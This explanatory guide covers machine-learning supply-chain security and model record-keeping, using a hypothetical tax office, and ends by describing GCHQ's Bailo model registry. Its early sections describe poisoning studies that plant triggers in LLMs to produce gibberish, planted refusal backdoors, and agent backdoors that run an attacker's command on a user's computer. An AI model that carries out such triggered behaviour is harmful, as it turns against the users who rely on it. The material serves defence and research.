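Training on the clean examples hardly affects how the model responds to the trigger, because the trigger never appears in them. Increasing the number of clean examples, N, makes the poisoned examples a smaller share of the dataset but doesn't train the model to unlearn them. This is a simplification, since a model may fail to learn something that appears only a few times in a long training run. But it suggests that the number of poisoned examples, k, could matter more than their percentage of the dataset, k/(N + k).

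Someone who only writes to the tax office has less power than the contractor. They choose what the letter says but not its label or the clerk's reply, so they would have to predict how clerks will respond.

### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, as researchers used to assume. For a large model, a share such as 0.1 per cent is an enormous amount of text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

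The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each main run used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a made-up keyword, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the keyword appeared.

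The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a model's output consists of improbable tokens. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

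Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This counts against an NSA recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. The agencies say this works only if the poisoned samples are few, but a few hundred were enough to plant the backdoor in these experiments. Clean training after the poisoning seems more promising, because it slowly weakened another backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

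These were simple backdoors in models much smaller than today's leading ones, and the team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw LLM into an assistant. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a training set at all.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that an attempt on a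 random page succeeds is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

The two results are not fully comparable, because the planted comments were readable questions and answers, not gibberish. Some developers also use software to rewrite web text before training models on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

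Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion weights, then trained the models further on clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5 per cent. General capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

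However, 0.1 per cent of that dataset was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run, and the team did not test the stronger trigger with so few. Nobody has shown that the few hundred documents that can make a model produce gibberish are also enough to make an agent attack its user.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning. A model with 709 million weights kept under 15 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for one with 65 million. The planted behaviours differ too much for either result to settle what would happen in a leading model. The tax office can't assume that a huge training set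 protects its LLM, or that its own fine-tuning will remove any planted behaviour.

### Data that changes after someone has checked it

Many large datasets are lists of links, and each user downloads the contents separately. If a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content the curator originally saw. The NSA and its partners call this split-view poisoning. They say that buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset of captioned images. An inexpensive remedy is for the curator to publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each item and for users to discard anything that no longer matches.

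Hashes don't help against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a site just before someone takes a snapshot of it. Wikipedia takes its snapshots at known times, and the agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have looked at them.

General web crawls are harder to protect because no curator approved an original version. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid such data. But a tax office that wants an LLM can hardly follow this advice, since developers train these models largely on web text. Common Crawl, for example, supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training set.

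The office could ask its supplier for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material, as the agencies recommend. This is weak assurance, because a company that never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. The agencies also make a better suggestion, that model providers describe how they filter data and show test results. But they call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no precise method.

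### Model files that run code

Saving a model means converting it into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Many ML developers do this with pickle, a tool built into Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. An attacker can add a call that steals passwords or installs other software. Python runs that call while loading the file, before anyone uses the model, and with all the access of the person who opened it. The model may still work perfectly afterwards.

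Martin R calls pickle inherently insecure and suggests other formats such as safetensors, which stores only the weights and a description of their layout. NCSC-NZ and its partners also recommend formats that cannot execute code, and say these rarely have significant downsides. This advice is among the easiest in the guidance to follow, because the tax office can refuse pickle files.

A safe format protects only the loading step, and malicious code can also be in an installation script or in the software that prepares inputs. Attackers can hide pieces of malware in the weights, which antivirus software may not scan, and have another program reassemble the pieces. A file in a safe format can also contain poisoned weights, because they are stored as numbers just like normal weights.

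### What hashes and signatures prove

Changing a single weight in a model file changes the file's cryptographic hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the publisher posts the hash, a tax office that has downloaded the model can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. A match shows that the office has the same file that the publisher hashed. This check gives little protection if the hash is on the same web page as the file, because an intruder who replaces one can replace the other.

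A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone who had the secret key signed this exact file. The office still needs to get the public key from a source it trusts, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything.

Signatures work well against impostors. The NCSC describes researchers who altered an LLM to give false answers and uploaded it to a public model hub, disguised as an unaltered copy of a popular model. A user who checked for the real publisher's signature would have noticed the fake.

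The NSA wants organisations to sign datasets too. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version, and the organisation should record every change in a log that people can add to but not edit. If a training database fails its check, the team should stop training and audit the database. For the tax office, this would expose an employee who quietly edited old replies after the team had approved them, but not one who wrote a misleading reply in the first place.

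### Scanners and reputable sources

A scanner searches a file for signs of malicious code, and registries such as Bailo can run one automatically. As an example of how to read the results, a model hub might scan a million files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 99 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
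| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. The hub's staff would have to investigate about 10,000 flagged files to find 99 malicious ones, and after a few hundred false alarms they might stop looking carefully. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a file is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000.

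That assumes the scanner catches 99 per cent of what attackers upload. Attackers can often run the same scanner and change a file until it passes. Martin R warns that scanners for pickle files may miss the most sophisticated exploits. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research which found that malicious files were still getting past the checks on popular sharing platforms.

This supports the advice to prefer reputable sources. If only one file in a million from a careful publisher is malicious, instead of one in 10,000, the tax office's risk is 100 times lower before any scanning. That advantage remains even if the scanner misses a new kind of attack. Almost every alarm on the publisher's files will be false, but an office that downloads five models a year would expect a false alarm only once in 20 years. It can reject any flagged file and choose another, which a hub with 10,000 flagged files cannot do.

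A supplier's reputation reflects its past conduct. NCSC-NZ and its partners say that trusted sources reduce the risk without eliminating it, and advise treating everything from the web as untrusted. Popularity is a poor substitute for reputation, because impostors copy popular names. If the advice to use trusted sources leads most organisations to rely on the same few companies, one poisoned release could reach all of them.

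### Bills of materials

A machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The NCSC suggests generating one to find external components and assess their risks. NCSC-NZ and its partners, who call it an AIBOM, want organisations to require one from suppliers and keep it up to date.

Until recently, suppliers had little official guidance on what to put in the list. The G7 countries' cyber-security agencies published minimum elements for it, in seven groups, on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) intends these to supplement the elements of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), since an AI system is also software. CISA and agencies in many other countries updated the ordinary elements on 29 July with the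 *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced an American version from 2021. The G7 elements are voluntary, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says they will probably change as the technology does.

An ML-BOM is most useful after someone finds a problem. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains a backdoor, the tax office can search its lists and learn within minutes which of its models used it. But each list is only the supplier's account of what went in, so it may be incomplete. It also helps less with web data, because an entry such as "Common Crawl, December 2025" covers a huge number of pages and does not identify the 250 that matter. Model cards (structured summaries of what a model is for) can add some detail about training data and known limitations.

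### Labellers, untrusted data and the development environment

The NCSC advises vetting labellers in proportion to the harm that deliberate mislabelling could do. Where vetting isn't feasible, it suggests splitting the dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it. One labeller's share may still be large enough for an attack. If 20 contractors each label 2,500 of the tax office's letters, a dishonest one can introduce 250 false labels by mislabelling a tenth of their share.

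It would help more if a second person labelled some of the same letters. Suppose a colleague relabels a random 10 per cent of each share, or 250 letters, and honest people disagree on 2 per cent. The office would expect about five disagreements for an honest contractor and about 30 for the dishonest one. A contractor who altered only ten letters would probably escape notice, though ten might not be enough to plant a backdoor.

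The NCSC treats untrusted data as a last resort because researchers have tested the methods for detecting poisoned data mainly in academic settings. Many of these methods compare training samples with one another and look for an outlying group. According to *GradSentry* (2026), this requires enough data and is especially difficult when poisoned samples are heavily outnumbered, as a careful attacker would ensure. *GradSentry* instead proposes scoring each sample separately, using the change it would make to the model's weights. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) has an LLM rewrite every sample before fine-tuning to remove triggers. The tax office would have to check that the rewriting did not also change dates and amounts in its letters.

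The NCSC's alternatives include synthetic data and methods that need fewer examples. These have their own problems. For example, a program that generates data can exaggerate patterns in the original data. If the tax office used an outside LLM to write practice letters, it would also add another supplier.

To keep intruders from changing data before training, the NCSC wants developers to get their computing infrastructure from trusted suppliers, install updates promptly, and give each person access only to what their work requires. Developers should also log who opens or changes datasets and models and, where necessary, require two people to approve a change. These measures are not specific to ML, but recovery takes longer than after an ordinary break-in because developers have to work out which models were trained on the altered data and retrain them.

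### A correctly signed, poisoned model

Suppose an attacker plants text on the web, the LLM company collects it, and the trained model contains a backdoor that the company doesn't know about. The company signs the file and the tax office downloads it. The office carries out every check it can:

| Check | Result | What the office has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Good reputation | The company has been careful in the past |
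| Hash and signature | Valid | The company released this exact file |
| File format | Weights only | Loading the file does not run hidden code |
| Scanner | No alarm | The file contains nothing the scanner recognises |
| ML-BOM | Lists a web crawl | Where the company says its data came from |
| Performance tests | Normal | The model works on letters without the trigger |

All of these results are correct, but the model still contains the backdoor. A signature shows who released a file, not how the model behaves. NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge that verification does not cover changes made before publication. They hope that fuller records of a dataset's history will help. Such records would reveal an insider who altered the data partway through, but not a web page that was malicious from the start, because its history would show no tampering. They also suggest rebuilding the model from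 its listed components, but even if the office could afford to do this, the rebuilt model would have the same backdoor.

The office can't find the trigger by trying every possibility, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Researchers are working on better methods. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for recovering triggers when the investigator has the weights but not the training data, as the office would. However, it assumes that the investigator already knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

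The signature becomes useful again once someone discovers the backdoor. The company can identify the affected file by its hash, and every organisation that kept a record can check whether it has that file. Until then, the office has to limit what a bad model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the harmful command has to appear at that point whatever the trigger is. The tax office's model can only write drafts, so the equivalent is that every draft has to pass the fixed rules and the clerk's review.

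## Keeping records of models and datasets

Models and datasets change frequently for good reasons. The tax office adds recent letters to its training data, corrects wrong labels, and retrains its sorting model when the law changes. Someone planting a backdoor makes the same kinds of change, often with the same tools. The NCSC warns that this makes malicious changes hard to tell from legitimate updates, so it treats record-keeping as a security measure. Staff can recognise an unauthorised change only if they know which changes were authorised. To undo it, they need an earlier version they have reason to trust, called a known good state. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, operators should make sure they can restore one.

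### Version control, model cards and data cards

Version control means keeping every version of a file, with a note of who changed it, when and how, so that people can compare versions or return to an old one. The NCSC also wants version control tools to let a colleague review a change before it takes effect. Datasets and models need separate histories, since developers can train several models on one dataset or one model on several datasets.

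Metadata is information about a file, such as its origin, its owner and the date by which someone must delete it. A model card gathers a model's metadata into a short summary. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a card of one or two pages that describes the model's intended uses, the uses it is not meant for, its training data and its test results. They were mainly concerned with models that work worse for some groups of people, but they also included a version number so that users could match a known bug to the right version.

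A data card does the same job for a dataset. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) emphasises facts that shaped the data but that nobody could infer from it. For example, a reader of the tax office's 50,000 training letters could not tell that the office had left out every case in legal dispute.

An evaluation runs a model on test inputs and measures the results. A model card can only report what someone says they measured, perhaps on an earlier version of the model or on easier data. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and found that about 88 per cent of model authors had overstated performance in their cards. The UK government therefore tells operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

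### The fields that help an investigation

The NCSC leaves owners to decide which metadata matter most for each asset, but wants a consistent format that people and programs can read. It suggests the fields below, each of which could help someone investigate a fault or an attack.

| Field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Dataset: how someone collected it | Work out who could have inserted bad examples |
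| Dataset: creator or maintainer | Ask whether a change was intentional |
| Dataset: key measurements and number of examples per label | Compare versions and look for sudden shifts |
| Dataset: intended use and limitations | Check whether the data ever covered this kind of case |
| Dataset: sensitivity | Judge how serious a leak would be |
| Model: training dataset | Trace a fault to its data and find other models that share it |
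| Model: creator or contact | Learn about decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Model: intended scope and limitations | Tell misuse from malfunction |
| Model: hash or signature | Establish whether the running file is the approved one |
| Both: retention time and method of destruction | Know which evidence should still exist and which copies should not |

For public training data, the UK government wants developers to record the source, such as a web address, and the date of collection. The government's reason is that people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and developers can then use these records to check whether a page reported as poisoned was in their dataset. It also wants them to log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that an LLM receives with every request.

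Attackers can target the records too. The NSA and its partners warn that malicious changes to metadata put the whole system at risk. People who can alter a model should therefore not be able to change its existing records.

### Owners and technical debt

The NCSC wants every model and dataset to have an owner who is responsible for managing it securely, ideally someone who helped create it. It also asks organisations to consider the risk of publishing an owner's personal details. A tax office, for example, could instead record a job title and a shared mailbox, which would stay valid after the owner leaves.

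Pushkarna and colleagues recommend that owners assign each field of the card to the person best placed to fill it in, and do so while the dataset is being made. They also found that readers valued "known unknowns". A blank field could mean that nobody knows the answer, the supplier is keeping it secret, or the question does not apply, so the card should give the reason.

Technical debt is the extra work that a team creates for later by taking shortcuts. For example, training a model on a file called "letters_final_2" without recording its source saves a few minutes, but a year later somebody may spend a week reconstructing what was in it. By then, other models may depend on the same file. The NCSC advises dealing with this debt as early as possible, and regards versioning, documentation and ownership as ways to limit it.

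### A sorting model that starts to misroute letters

Suppose the tax office replaces version 13 of its letter-sorting model with version 14 on a Monday. About 300 of the 10,000 letters that arrive each day are appeals against penalties, and version 14 wrongly sends 70 per cent of them to general enquiries. This adds 210 errors a day to the usual 200. Clerks re-sort 200 random letters each day as a check, and they now find about eight errors a day instead of four. One such day could be chance, but by Wednesday evening they have found about 25 errors where they expected 12, and they call the model's owner.

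The owner's team works through the records:

1. The hash of the running file matches the one on version 14's card, so nobody has swapped the file since its approval.
2. The team runs both versions on the same old letters. Version 13 sorts the appeals correctly and version 14 does not, so the cause is the new model and not a change in the post.
3. The two model cards show the same training settings but different data. Version 13 learned from version 8 of the dataset, and version 14 from version 9.
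4. The data cards show that letters labelled as penalty appeals fell from 1,500 to 450, while general enquiries rose by 1,050.
5. The change log shows that one account relabelled all 1,050 letters on a Friday evening.

The log shows which account made the change, but not why. A clerk may have misread a new labelling guide, or an intruder may have used a stolen password. The dataset's owner can say whether anyone approved the change. Whatever the cause, the office restores version 13 of the model and version 8 of the dataset, then re-sorts the 30,000 letters that version 14 handled.

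If version 14's card did not name its dataset, the third step would fail. The office could still restore version 13, but it wouldn't know which data had caused the fault. With six saved versions of the dataset, it might have to train a model on each and compare them, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for an LLM. The office also couldn't search for other models trained on the bad labels, and the next update might bring the fault back.

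The office also needs to know which model version handled each letter, because a taxpayer whose appeal was misdirected may challenge the penalty months later. The Australian Government's *Apply version control practices* recommends that users be able to see which version of each component was in use when a decision was made, and that the records support appeals, court cases and audits. Agencies must also record who approved the models, training data and main training settings.

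### Models that keep learning

Continual learning makes these records harder to keep. It can improve security, because a model that adapts to new inputs stays accurate and its constant changes make it harder to attack. But it also lets people outside the development team influence the model. The NCSC says that a retrained model "should be treated as a new model", because new training can shift the boundaries between categories and cause errors on inputs the model used to get right. The differences may be largest on unusual inputs, where the old model was already least reliable. Tests of version 13 are therefore weak evidence about version 14, even if their training data differs by only a few hundred letters.

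The NCSC suggests using recorded measurements as an alarm. Let mₜ be the share of test letters that version t marks "no action needed". The office could alert a person whenever mₜ differs by more than two percentage points from the previous version's share, mₜ₋₁, or the original version's, m₀. The second comparison catches slow changes. If an attacker's letters raise the share by 0.3 points a week, no weekly change reaches two points, but the total change exceeds two points in the seventh week.

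A patient attacker can make an attack look like drift. This matters because the NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. Running the same test letters through every version of the model helps, because a shift in their results cannot come from a change in the incoming post. It still doesn't show whether the model learned the change from legitimate or malicious letters, so someone has to examine the new data. If staff approve a changed model and make it the new baseline, the attacker can shift the results by another two points.

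Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, works only if the office keeps versions from before the attack began, which may be months before anyone noticed it. The office also has to restore or clean the dataset, or the next round of training will teach the model the same fault. The restored model also lacks whatever the model legitimately learned after that version was saved. To reduce the need for rollback, the NCSC suggests running an updated model alongside the old one in an isolated environment, or trying it on a small group of users first.

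Some systems learn without changing their weights. The NCSC uses "continual learning" for any case in which data collected during operation affects a model's behaviour. That would include an assistant that stores notes about each user, or one that retrieves past letters and adds them to the LLM's input. Such a system's output is f(x, m, r; w), where x is the user's input, m is the stored memory, r is the retrieved text and w is the weights. The model's hash covers only w. Two clerks could therefore put the same question to the same approved model and get different answers, and no one could tell why from the model's version number.

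The tax office would also have to version the document collection, log which documents the system retrieved for each draft, and record where every stored note came from. It could then remove a malicious note or document without resetting everyone else's memory. Testing is harder. The NSA and its partners call for verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Applying this literally to memory and retrieval would require a test after every letter. A nightly run of fixed test letters is more practical, but a harmful document could affect drafts for most of a day before the next test.

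### Archiving and destruction

After consulting on its code of practice, the UK government added a principle on the end of a system's life, which covers retiring a model and transferring it to a new owner. The NCSC wants organisations to record a model's expected lifespan in its metadata from the start, and gives them the choice of archiving or destruction. In choosing, they should consider how long they may need to explain or defend actions based on the model's output, and whether they would need the logs, weights or training data to do so.

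Deleting training data does not change a model's weights, so an LLM that has memorised a taxpayer's letter can still reproduce parts of it. A model also tends to have a lower loss on texts it was trained on than on similar texts outside its training data. Someone who already has a letter and can measure the model's loss on it may therefore be able to infer that it was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. These risks are presumably why the NCSC lists the dataset's retention time as part of the model's metadata. When the letters reach their deletion date, someone also has to decide what happens to every model trained on them.

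The tax office has to balance a taxpayer's interest in challenging a decision against everyone else's privacy. It could treat its two models differently. The small sorting model contains only word weights and can output only a category, so the office can keep it until the appeal period ends with little risk. The LLM is more dangerous to keep, and the office can probably defend the LLM's replies without the weights, because a clerk approved each reply and the office has copies of what it sent.

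When the office destroys a model or dataset, it has to destroy every copy. The NSA and its partners recommend secure methods for erasing drives, such as overwriting the data or destroying the key that decrypts it, but the office can use these only on drives it knows about. The NCSC is particularly concerned about models on devices outside controlled environments, so the office should record where it has installed each version of a model.

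### How complete model cards are in practice

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had model cards and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields. But much of the safety information was too vague to use, such as a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" with no description of how the model was tested. Developers also rarely disclosed which other models they had used to develop theirs, for example to generate training data. More popular models did not have more thorough safety and governance documentation.

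*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers far more models in less depth, using an automatic tool to extract records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Only 39 per cent named a dataset, 17 per cent gave technical limitations and 10 per cent included a safety-risk assessment. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, probably because it missed statements that were there. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that roughly 60 per cent of a sample of 100 model cards discussed uses outside the model's scope.

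Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers rarely update documentation when they change a model. For security, an outdated card can be worse than a missing one, because an investigator may trust it. These studies cover public models, many from individuals or small teams, so a department's internal records could be better. But the tax office's LLM is itself a public model, and the office can't fill in facts that its supplier never recorded.

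### Paperwork and automatic checks

One objection to documentation is that people fill in the boxes only because a release requires it, and nobody reads the result. Erfan and colleagues found strong evidence of this. The description field was filled in for 99.99 per cent of their records, but only 211 of the 97,940, or 0.22 per cent, had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text. A rule requiring a description would have passed nearly all of them. LLMs may make the problem worse, because fluent text is harder to recognise as empty than a placeholder, and researchers are working on having software write the cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026).

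The NCSC recommends machine-readable records partly so that security and monitoring tools can use them, but public model cards are far from consistent enough for this. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information, so a program that looks for one heading would miss information listed under the others. They instead used software that searched the web for each model's documentation and had three LLMs vote on how detailed it was, which cost less than $3 for 50 models. That is cheap enough to repeat after every release, but it doesn't check whether what developers disclosed is true.

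Automatic checks are most useful when they compare a record with something outside it. A program at the tax office could recompute a model's hash, confirm that the named dataset version exists, recount its labels, and check that the owner still works there. It could then block training or release if anything failed to match. Better still, software can fill in these fields itself, so nobody has to remember the details later. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed ML-BOM during training, with details of the datasets and computing environment. This works only for facts that a computer can observe. A person still has to write the fields that need judgement, such as whether a model suits penalty appeals and what its limitations are, and someone else has to read them.

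## Bailo, the model registry built by GCHQ

A model registry is a searchable store of models with their versions, documentation and permissions. Bailo, GCHQ's registry, keeps each model card beside the files it describes and controls who can approve and download them. The NCSC recommends a digital catalogue that users can search and filter, and names Bailo in its principles as a way to store searchable model cards alongside models. Bailo is under Crown copyright, but GCHQ releases it under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can run, inspect or change the code.

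The project's introductory file, GCHQ's *Bailo*, lists five aims for managing the machine learning life cycle: scalability, impact, collaboration, compliance, and sharing. GCHQ's *What is Bailo?* gives more concrete goals, including a central repository, reuse of existing models, standard packaging, consistent review, and support for monitoring models in operation.

Sharing models can conflict with compliance. A pensions office might save months by reusing the tax office's letter-sorting model, but each extra copy is another that someone could steal or misuse. Bailo lets people search for models in a marketplace but requires them to apply before downloading one.

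### From deployments to releases

GCHQ created the public code repository on 5 February 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gchq/bailo*. In an early version, 0.0.5, users requested a "deployment" of a model, which covered all its approved versions, including later ones. The release notes in Safety's *Bailo*, a listing by a company that checks software packages, also introduce "ungoverned deployments", which skipped the request form and approval and were labelled to show this. This is convenient for experiments, but the label does not stop an experimental copy from being used in real work.

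Version 2 works with releases and access requests instead. GCHQ made it the main version, and in late 2025 the introductory file still carried a warning that the team was removing version 1. DepScope's *bailo* lists 3.7.1 as the current version of Bailo's Python client on 27 April 2026. The server has probably reached a similar number, since the notes for version 2.5.0 cover the client and the server together.

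### What each component stores

Bailo consists of several programs. A 2026 version of GCHQ's introductory file lists six main components and an optional link to Stroom, GCHQ's platform for storing and analysing data. The scanners are also optional.

| Component | What it does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| NGINX | Receives web traffic and passes it on | Nothing lasting |
| User interface | Shows the pages that people use | Nothing lasting |
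| API | Handles each request and checks permissions | Nothing lasting; it writes to the stores below |
| MongoDB, a database | Holds the records | Model cards, releases, reviews, access requests and scan results |
| S3-type file store | Holds uploaded files | Weights, code and other files |
| Docker registry | Holds container images | Packages of software that are ready to run |
| Scanners (optional) | Check files and images | Lists of known malware and vulnerabilities |
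| Stroom (optional) | Analyses events | A log of activity in Bailo |

Because the stores are separate, an intruder who can write directly to the file store might replace a model's weights without any review. Backups also have to cover all three main stores, because a restored database is of little use if the weights it refers to are missing.

### A model's route from registration to use

Suppose the tax office installs Bailo and registers its letter-sorting model. The model would go through these steps:

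1. The model's owner creates an entry and chooses a schema, which defines the questions on the model card. GCHQ's *Upload a Schema* allows only administrators to add new schemas.
2. The owner fills in the card.
3. Following GCHQ's *Completing the Model*, the owner opens the model's settings and selects the roles that will review it.
4. The owner uploads the weights and any other files that users need, as in GCHQ's *Uploading files*. The owner can also add a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. GCHQ's *Model Images* gives the commands for this.
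5. If the administrator has set up scanners, they check the uploaded files automatically, according to GCHQ's *Scanning Files*.
6. The owner drafts a release. The form in GCHQ's *Creating a release* asks for a version number and release notes, and lets the owner attach files and images.
7. The reviewers approve the release or request changes. Bailo then emails their response to the owner, as GCHQ's *Reviewing a Release* describes.
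8. The post-room team, which wants to run the model, submits an access request. According to GCHQ's *What is an Access Request?*, this step lets the people managing the model authorise its users and keep track of them.
9. The model's senior responsible officer approves the request or asks for changes. Under GCHQ's *What's an access request?*, nobody else can make this decision.
10. The team creates an access token, a secret credential that a program can use to log in, and downloads the release.
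11. The owner checks periodically that the card is still accurate.

When people create a token, they choose which models it works with and which actions it allows, according to GCHQ's *What are Personal Access Tokens?*. GCHQ's *Programmatic Authentication with Bailo* lists two permissions, one for downloading files and one for downloading images. Limiting tokens this way supports least privilege, the practice of giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. If someone stole the token from the post-room server, they could download the sorting model but not the office's other models.

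GCHQ says an approved user can download files and "push docker images". Pushing normally means uploading, which a team that only runs a model doesn't need to do. "Push" may be a mistake for "pull", but the office should test this with an ordinary account before relying on it.

Developers can also do much of this work from their own programs. GCHQ's *Bailo Python Client* covers models, releases, schemas, access requests and data cards, and includes a worked example of tracking experiments with MLflow. At the end of each training run, the tax office's software could automatically create the release and fill in the dataset version and test scores.

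### Forms and scanners

The quality of Bailo's records depends on the questions the organisation writes. GCHQ supplies default forms with few questions and does not expect anyone to use them in production. GCHQ's *Creating and Uploading schemas* explains how to write better ones, with several pages, date fields and questions that depend on earlier answers. For example, the tax office could ask whether the training data contains personal details, and require an explanation if the owner answers yes. If the form has no question about who labelled the letters, an owner can complete it without mentioning the contractor.

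The form's author can also hide a section from the model card page. The answers remain in that version's metadata, so a hidden section is not a safe place for secrets.

Bailo supports scanning files with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and ModelScan, which looks for unsafe code in model files. GCHQ's *Artefact Scanners* adds Trivy, which checks container images for known vulnerabilities and generates a software bill of materials for each image. The bill of materials doesn't include the letters used to train the model, so the tax office still has to record those on the model card or a data card.

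GCHQ lists Pickle, H5 and SavedModel as formats that ModelScan supports. The example file in GCHQ's upload instructions, `yolov4.onnx`, is in ONNX format, which is not on that list. ClamAV could still check such a file for known malware, but a clean result would not mean that a specialist tool had examined the model.

It is also unclear which scanners run by default. GCHQ's user guide says that ClamAV and ModelScan do, but the administration guide lists no scanners as enabled by default. A new administrator should test this by uploading a harmless file that antivirus programs are designed to flag. The user guide explains how to view scan results and rescan a file, but it does not describe a rule that blocks a release when a scan flags a file. Unless the office has confirmed such a rule, its reviewers need to check the results themselves.

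Although the Bailo client is genuine, DepScope's automated assessment warns that it might be an impostor because its name resembles that of a popular package called `build`. The same page also rates the client "safe to use".

### Approving a release, granting access and judging safety

Bailo records two kinds of approval, and people can easily mistake either of them for a finding that the model is safe. The three decisions answer different questions:

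| Decision | Question | Who decides | A mistake the tax office could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a release | Is this version ready to offer to users? | Reviewers in the roles the owner selected | Approving a version that nobody has tested on penalty appeals |
| Granting access | May this person or team use the model for this purpose? | The senior responsible officer | Letting the debt team use a letter-sorter to decide whom to visit |
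| Judging safety | Will the model behave acceptably in this system, even under attack? | Whoever the organisation appoints | Treating the two approvals as proof that there is no backdoor |

Whether a release is sound and whether a particular team should use it are separate decisions. The letter-sorting model may work well, but it was not trained to identify vulnerable debtors, so the debt team should not have it. The post-room team may have a good reason to use the model and still receive a faulty version.

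Access also seems to apply to the whole model rather than to one version. The sample access request in GCHQ's *Webhooks* contains a model's identifier, a list of users and an end date, but no version number. If the senior responsible officer grants access after reading about version 13, the team could probably download version 14 without asking again, which is convenient for small fixes. For a major retraining, the office could register a separate model, which would require a new request.

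GCHQ's instructions require an approved access request before a user can download a release, but do not mention whether the release itself must be approved. An organisation that wants to require both approvals should therefore test whether a user with access can download a release that reviewers have sent back.

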